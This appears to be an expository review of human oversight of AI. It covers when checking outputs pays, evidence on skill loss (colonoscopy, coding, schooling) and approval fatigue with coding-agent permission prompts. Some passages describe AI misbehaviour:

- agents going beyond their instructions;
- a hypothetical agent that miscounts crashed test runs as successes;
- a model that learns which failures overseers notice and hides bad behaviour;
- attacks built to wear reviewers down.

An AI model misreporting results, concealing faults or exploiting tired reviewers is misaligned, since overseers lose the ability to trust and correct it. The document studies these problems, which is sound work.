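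The formula even flatters checking, because it leaves out underreliance. A checker who looks at right answers will sometimes overturn them. If f is the share of right answers that the checker overturns, and each costs as much as an error that goes through, the gain from a check before its cost is

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L.

For the assistant that is wrong 2% of the time and a checker who wrongly overturns just one right answer in 100, this is $10.00 − $9.80, or 20 cents. A more reliable assistant gives more right answers that a checker could wrongly overturn, so the checker has to be very good to be of any use.

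The chance that a checker catches an error also depends on the assistant. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, q₀ is the nearest equivalent to d. If an error costs $1,000 and a check costs $20, a checker with a q₀ of 36.7% is worth using once the AI is wrong more than about 5% of the time. With a q₀ of 20.6%, that threshold rises to nearly 10%. An assistant that sways its checkers therefore makes checking look like a waste of money, although changing what the checkers see may be cheaper than stopping the checks.

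### Better AI and less effort

A small improvement in an assistant can let more errors through if it makes checking no longer worth the cost. In the example, checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 4%. If the rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, a sensible reviewer stops checking, and the number of errors that go through rises from 250 to 350 per 10,000 outputs. The total cost still falls, from $450,000 to $350,000, because it no longer includes $200,000 for checks. But in a case like asylum, claimants suffer the extra errors while the office saves the money.

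In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua derives a similar result from a model in which a person can always reach the right decision by making an effort. As the AI improves, the person more often decides the effort isn't worth it, so decisions can get worse before they get better. In the same model, algorithm aversion improves decisions because people who underrate the AI keep making the effort. Both results depend on the assumption that effort leads to the right decision.

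To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could mark the recruiters' decisions. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The estimates below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

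| Accuracy of the AI | Recruiter followed it | Time per application | Recruiter was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent over a third less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that their decisions were worse is much weaker, since the difference of one percentage point is well within chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The figures do not support the claim, sometimes made about the experiment, that recruiters did worse with good AI than with no AI.

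The 53% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. To depart from the weaker AI that often and still be right 75% of the time, recruiters would have had to overturn about 95% of its mistakes, which is a lot to expect of people who were right 72% of the time unaided.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. If recruiters had always followed the 85% AI, they would have been right about 85% of the time, so using their own judgment lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. He concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The last row of the table supports him. Even when told in the instructions that the AI was right in more than 99% of cases, recruiters overruled it 15% of the time. More experienced recruiters gained less from it than the others did.

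Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI more warmly and gave a higher figure for it, so the wording may have relaxed people more than the number did. Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller drop in effort. Their fact-checkers put in 9% to 11% less effort when they could see the AI's probability, and the effect on how much they found out for themselves was small.

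### Where the calculation fails

The formula gives the right answer only if L includes every loss and the person deciding whether to check counts all of it. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost $1,000, as before, but the remaining one costs $500,000. The average loss per error is then $5,990, and checking an output from the 2% assistant saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,990, or about $60, which is three times the $20 cost of the check. But a reviewer who answers for only the first $1,000 of any loss still saves only $10 by checking, and so stops. Over 10,000 outputs, checking everything would cost $200,000 and prevent about $599,000 of losses, most of which would fall on other people.

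The reviewer will not learn quickly from experience, because only one output in 5,000 contains a very damaging error, and someone who handles 20 outputs a day would meet one about once a year. Checking only the outputs where a mistake could be disastrous would take less work, if the reviewer could identify them from the output alone.

The arithmetic also doesn't account for errors that share a cause. For example, 200 errors may all occur because an assistant misreads a certain date format on every form. Institutions that buy the same system also share its flaws. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a flash crash, in which many trading systems misinterpret the same news and sell together. Errors that occur together can cause much larger losses than the same errors spread over a year.

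Errors that the AI and its checker share are the hardest to catch, because the checker is likely to be wrong about the outputs that need correcting. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap on a scale where 0 means two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The overlap was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the models and people working without AI help. On those tasks, a group of ordinary people was therefore a more independent check than a second model, though the people were slightly less accurate than either model. When people had AI help, their errors overlapped more with the model's.

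Conditions can also change after people stop checking. If the developer updates the assistant, or it starts receiving claims from a country it has rarely dealt with, its error rate might climb from 2% back to 10%. With nobody checking, 1,000 errors per 10,000 outputs would go through, twice as many as when people checked the old assistant's outputs. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can readjust an AI's stated probabilities if conditions change slowly, but the designer needs recent cases in which someone has established the right answer.

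An office can get such cases by checking a random sample, even when checking every output would be wasteful. For $6,000, it could check 300 of the 10,000 outputs. If checkers catch half of the errors in the outputs they check, they would expect to find about 3 at an error rate of 2% and about 15 at 10%. A sample that small would easily miss the one error in 5,000 that costs $500,000.

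## Dependence and the loss of skill over time

An office that has stopped checking its AI assistant can resume checking if the assistant gets worse, but only if somebody there can still do the work. According to premise 3 of the argument about oversight, continued use weakens that ability. The test of whether a person or an organisation depends on an assistant is what they can still do when it is taken away.

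Testing whether someone has become dependent on AI requires comparing their work without it to their work before they had it. Suppose a translator finishes 10 pages a day before she has AI and 16 with it. If the tool fails one day and she finishes 10, the drop shows how much the tool helps her, but she still works as well alone as before. If she finishes 7, she has lost some of her own ability and has become dependent. People who say they could not manage without AI may mean either that it helps them a lot or that they have lost skill.

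An organisation can become dependent on AI even if none of its staff lose any skill. A benefits office with 40 caseworkers might adopt AI summaries and lay off 15 caseworkers. The other 25 may read files as well as before, but they could not handle the caseload without the tool, and retraining them would not help.

### Three kinds of loss

An accountant who used to find errors in clients' books by reading them may lose some of that skill after five years of letting an assistant do it, but a few weeks of practice might bring it back. A trainee who has always had the assistant never learned to find the errors and would need proper training. A colleague might be as skilled as ever but not know one client's current situation, because the assistant has handled that client since the spring. An afternoon with the files would bring him up to date.

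All three do badly on the day the assistant fails, so their performance that day does not by itself show which kind of loss each has suffered. How long each takes to recover tells us more. The trainee's loss is the easiest to miss because someone who never had the skill shows no decline in a before-and-after comparison.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described all three losses among the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

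Taking over from an automated system requires control skills, which deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored the system for years may have lost much of that skill. People also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Operators also need to know how the plant behaves in order to deal with an unfamiliar fault. They acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily when they use it less often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

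Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have time for this and must act on very little information.

Asking the operator only to monitor the computer does not help much. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the company should trust that judgment now. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to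 step in.

Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and process plants differ from offices. Someone who edits an assistant's drafts still practises reading and some writing. An official who has lost track of a case can usually put off the decision for a day, but an operator with a failing reactor cannot wait that long.

The engineer Mica Endsley studied the out-of-the-loop performance problem, the difficulty people have in taking over when an automatic system fails. She attributed it to a loss of skill and of situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people on a navigation task in which an expert system, an early form of AI, helped them. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed, and people who had kept more control over the decisions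 lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people with more automation were passively receiving answers instead of working things out.

A lawyer who lets an assistant answer 60 emails in a negotiation could end up in the same position. She still knows the law, but if the other side calls, she may not know what she has already conceded.

### Doctors on days without AI

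The best-known evidence that a skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics then used the system on some days but not others. The study compared 19 doctors' performance without AI in the three months before the system arrived with their performance on AI-free days in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

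Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the AI, it was 25.3%. Comparing only the days with and without the AI would suggest that it raised detection by 3 points, even though the doctors had found adenomas in a larger share of patients before they had it.

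All the doctors got the AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the extra work may have left the doctors tired or hurried. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find.

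The patients also differed. More of them were men, who have adenomas more often, but the group was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

Some of the results don't fit a general loss of skill very well. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same. Most of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The clinics with the highest rates at the start also fell the most. We would expect this pattern if the high early rates were partly luck, an explanation that Budzyń and colleagues raise for the clinics.

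van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, suggest that doctors with AI may spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply on the same page, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

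*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the final rate was no real improvement on the first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The study therefore found no lasting gain or loss in polyp detection from using AI.

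The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Doctors who expect to have the AI again the next day may pay less attention without it, but recover once it is permanently removed. Both results are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the Polish interval includes a fall of less than 2 points. A true fall of 3 or 4 points would be consistent with both results, although the two teams counted different kinds of growth.

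### Ten minutes of help

Randomly assigning who gets AI avoids the problem of a changing mix of patients. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this online with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading questions in the other. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. After about ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone.

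| Last three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

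About half of the gap in each experiment consists of problems that people skipped. For example, among people who had used AI for reading questions, the solve rate was 13 points lower and the skip rate 7 points higher. They may have been able to answer some of the skipped questions but unwilling to try. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, and people whose jobs depend on the result might persist for longer. The people who never had AI had also just practised on the earlier problems, so part of the gap may be learning that the AI users missed rather than ability they lost.

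In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the last problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. Because people chose how to use the assistant, this is only weak evidence that hints are harmless. The few who had access to it but reported not using it solved 89%, so the most capable or motivated people probably used it least. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once it was removed.

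### Learning a skill with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people who had AI from when they began learning something. According to a summary by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior programmers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz afterward, without AI, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

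The 12 people who let the assistant write or repair their code averaged less than 40%. Another 12 used it to understand the code or the concepts behind it. When these 12 were grouped by how they worked, each group averaged at least 65%, though one group had only two people. Again, people chose their own way of working.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task if AI does it, but replies that employers pay engineers to deliver working software. He says someone who learns three-quarters as much from each task could still learn more overall by doing more tasks. That person would have to do a third more tasks just to learn the same amount. The trial's quiz scores, 50% with AI and 67% without, happen to match his three-quarters, but the AI users saved only two minutes in 25, which allows about 9% more tasks. Goedecke notes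 that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and that the others were 25% faster. The trial used GPT-4o, already an old model, so people with current tools would probably save more time, but might write less of the code themselves.

In schools and universities, the effect of AI on skill seems to depend on what the AI does for the learner. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Practice scores in mathematics rose by 48% with an ordinary chatbot and by 127% with an AI tutor designed to make students think. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than students who had never used AI, while the tutor group scored no worse.

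Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who could use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay did better on a test without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains faded for students who had the AI write for them. In a university course on mathematical proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students with early access to AI help scored 2.6 points higher on homework but no better on the exam (70.0 against 71.5). A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought these students had learned more.

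There is less evidence from workplaces. Tsipursky mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked AI-assisted training to better independent colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors.

In a 2025 survey, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These self-reports show only a correlation. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought anyway, and a single survey cannot show whether anyone's thinking had declined. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 70%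 of US nurses and 77% of US physicians worry about losing skills through overreliance on AI, though this is not evidence that they have lost any.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have always given up skills when a tool could do the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares the few worrying findings about AI with a large body of more reassuring research on earlier technologies. It concludes that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if some might be less capable without it.

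Losing a skill generally does little harm if the tool's work needs no checking, or if people can check it with another skill they still practise. Calculators almost never get a sum wrong, so nobody needs to repeat it by hand, and a rough estimate is enough to catch a mistyped digit. Similarly, a clerk who cannot write a program to sort invoices by date can still see whether the invoices are in order.

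Checking other kinds of work takes much the same skill as doing it. For example, to notice that a summary of an asylum interview leaves out the decisive passage, an official has to read the interview and judge what matters, which is most of the work of summarising it. If the assistant writes all the summaries, the official loses the practice needed to check them.

There is only indirect evidence that people who lose skills by relying on AI become worse at catching its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, a skill that programmers need to check AI-written code, but their participants were learning something new, not losing a skill they already had. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones, so skill seems to help people resist an AI's mistakes. None of these researchers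 tested the effect directly by giving some professionals an assistant for a year, withholding it from others, and then counting how many of the assistant's errors each group caught.

### How gradual the loss is

Premise 3 describes a slow decline, but most of the experiments lasted an hour or less and tested people straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect they found would last even a few hours. They suggest that it could reinforce itself, because once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder, so they ask for help more often and get even more used to it. Their experiments did not follow anyone for long enough to test this prediction.

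Adding up short-run effects would give a wrong estimate of the long-run effect. If every session permanently lowered people's solve rate by 6 percentage points, someone who began by solving 77% of problems would solve none after 13 sessions. The effect must therefore fade between sessions or level off, and nobody knows at what point.

The longer studies give mixed results. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years, though growing experience may have hidden a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, fell from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items might explain the fall.

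The best evidence of a lasting effect is a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, which the same source summarises. They followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months and estimated that those who took up AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in exams taken without it, including later university entrance exams. The study did not assign AI use at random, so the students who took it up may have differed from the rest in other ways. They were also teenagers still learning basic skills, so their results are a poor guide to whether a trained official's skills would fade.

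## Human review of AI agents and of AI training

Loss of skill weakens oversight slowly, but oversight of an AI agent can be weak from the first day because the agent does too much for a person to follow. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were among the first to hand whole tasks to agents.

A user can read a chatbot's whole answer before acting on it, whereas an agent's early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had chosen to share. In these sessions, users made about 229,000 requests and agents carried out 2 million operations, such as reading a file or running a command, which is almost nine operations per request. With Anthropic's Claude Code, half of the turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, so a user trying to follow every operation would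 often have only a few seconds for each.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is both the customer who wants the work finished and the overseer who has to judge whether each step is safe. These roles conflict because every check delays the work.

### From request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a refund feature to the shop's software. Before it starts, she lists files it must never delete. The agent proposes a plan, and she corrects one point. It then asks permission to run several commands, writes the code and some tests, and reports that the tests pass. She looks through the changed lines and merges them into the shop's main program.

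| Point in the session | What she sees | What she may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Her own instructions | How the agent will fill the gaps in them |
| Plan | A description of the intended changes | Whether the agent will keep to it |
| Permission prompt | Usually a one-line command | What the command will do to her files |
| Work in progress | A log of actions and stated reasons | Whether those reasons are the real ones |
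| Tests | Pass or fail | Requirements that no test covers |
| Merge | The changed lines | Their effects on the rest of the program |

Permission prompts give a human reviewer the least information. Most show only the raw command, while plans and lists of changed lines are much more informative, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

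Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they handle such sessions. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and some read every line of code for important software. But they also took shortcuts, such as treating the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, or assuming the code was correct because it passed the tests. If the shop's agent forgot that refunds reduce a customer's total, it could easily make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

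### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue, a form of automation complacency that the checking procedure itself helps to cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

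A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

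The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which means many try to save their attention for risky requests.

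People may do better when a prompt describes consequences instead of commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, each explained in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Some approvals were hardly mistakes. The unrequested action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome.

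*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for more approvals can reduce safety, based on a model of a reviewer who tires, not an experiment on people. Suppose an agent could ask for approval 200 times in a session, and a reviewer catches dangerous commands at Anthropic's rates, 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks every time and the dangerous commands are spread evenly, the reviewer catches 8% of them. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches about 15% of all the dangerous commands.

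*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that when human approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy states. Attackers could also exploit perfunctory review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

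### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step an agent takes, though they interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic later reported that, by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

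Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change of strategy, in which users let the agent work and step in when necessary. There is a good case for this, because users who approve each command catch few of the dangerous ones, and programmers can usually undo changes to code. Users also seem to think harder about larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests.

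But more interruptions do not necessarily mean more control. A new user who gets five permission prompts per turn and rejects 3% of them would refuse something in about 14% of turns, which is more often than experienced users interrupt. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt, or interrupt because they have changed their minds. And interrupting comes too late if the agent has already done something that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database without a backup.

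Baumann and colleagues provide a partial check on Anthropic's data. The users they studied interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. They objected at about the same rate when the agent wrote virtually all of the code as when people wrote some of it themselves. Yet the code that agents wrote almost alone introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared code and 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent objections do not guarantee that people catch important flaws.

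An agent that asked for help whenever it was unsure would make the user's job easier. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. But Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns overall, less often than users interrupted it.

### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted mistakes so that they could measure what share people catch. Usage data cannot show that share because the total number of mistakes is unknown.

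In initial interviews, 12 regular users of generative AI described times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later, including one whose AI had cited an article that did not exist. Several had stayed busy approving commands or telling the AI to fix whatever had gone wrong, without thinking about the work.

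In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The code had to pass the checks before participants could move on, so they could hardly overlook these failures. The instructions warned them that passing did not guarantee correct code.

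Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They fixed 27.8% in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

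In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows participants' progress on the silent defects.

| What participants did | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Worked on a task with a silent defect | 71 |
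| Checked more than they had to | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways, such as by reading the code. Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. The largest drop came from people whose extra checks were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people had the evidence but misread it.

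In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

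Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). A company that surveys its reviewers' confidence measures only perceived oversight. A log of reviewers' clicks and tests measures behavioural oversight, which was present in almost every case they studied.

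A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that people watch a machine more closely after it fails and then relax, but only six people had a correct task in between. The overall rate of 39% is also specific to these tasks, since the rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%.

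### When human judgments become training data

A careless approval can affect later AI systems as well as the job at hand. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, in which people judge outputs and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", suggest that this could create a feedback loop:

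1. People who oversee agents for a long time become tired, inattentive or less skilled.
2. They approve outputs that are fluent and easy to skim, including some bad ones.
3. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains on them.
4. The next model produces more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to approve.
5. These outputs make the overseers even less critical.

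The evidence is strongest that people approve bad work, as Anthropic's testers and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* both did. There is weaker evidence that overseers get worse at reviewing. Their attention seems to fall within a session, but a lasting loss of skill is less certain. Training on human feedback is standard practice, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show how often developers train on tired users' approvals without other checks. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, so human ratings can reward the wrong qualities. It is conjecture that training on poor approvals makes models harder to oversee, which in turn makes overseers even worse. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and present no data that track a model through it.

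Part of the problem could arise even if overseers stayed alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people had to deal with visible defects but accepted 61% of the silent ones. Training a model on those decisions would discourage visible mistakes but reward most silent ones. Mitchell and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a model could learn which failures its overseers are likely to notice and hide its bad behaviour from them.

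The loop could also operate within a single product. Some researchers have proposed permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions when to stop asking for approval. If the user approved earlier requests out of fatigue, the system would learn to ask less often from approvals that may not reflect the user's preferences. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

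Mitchell and colleagues answer two objections besides the view that people will adapt to agents. One is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but argue that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting job or a reviewer without the right expertise. Yan's results suggest that clearer prompts may help more than this argument implies, although people who saw them still approved two-fifths of the unrequested actions.

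The other objection is that oversight will matter less as AI systems become better aligned, meaning they more reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot produce those advances if the people giving the preferences no longer judge well. They want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. Developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people, which would weaken the loop by removing tired reviewers but would also remove a chance for people to correct the model.

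### Oversight inside AI companies

AI companies have the same problem, because agents now write much of their code. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, as it is inside the company. A separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In the test where people blocked 13.6% of the commands, this check blocked 89%. In one case at Anthropic, it stopped an agent from shutting down hundreds of chips that were training models.

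This is good evidence that something can make up for weak human checking of dangerous commands. But the check may not be as good as a careful expert. It missed 17% of an earlier set of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Checking an agent's commands also doesn't show whether its research is sound. Suppose a safety researcher asks an agent to test a system for detecting misbehaving models. The agent writes the test and counts every crashed run as a success for the system. None of its commands is dangerous, and its report is clear and well written, but the results make the detection system look better than it is. If the company then relies on that system to monitor its next model, the unnoticed error weakens its oversight of that model.

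Nobody has run such an experiment on safety researchers, but the results from similar work are not reassuring. An agent's preferences determined most of the methods that data analysts chose, and people with AI help became worse at judging the items that the AI got wrong. Researchers also usually read the agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic designed its automated check to hide the agent's explanations from the checking model, so that the agent could not persuade the model to approve a bad action.

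## What effective oversight requires, and what the law asks for

Many rules for AI systems call for human oversight but don't say what the overseer must be able to do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

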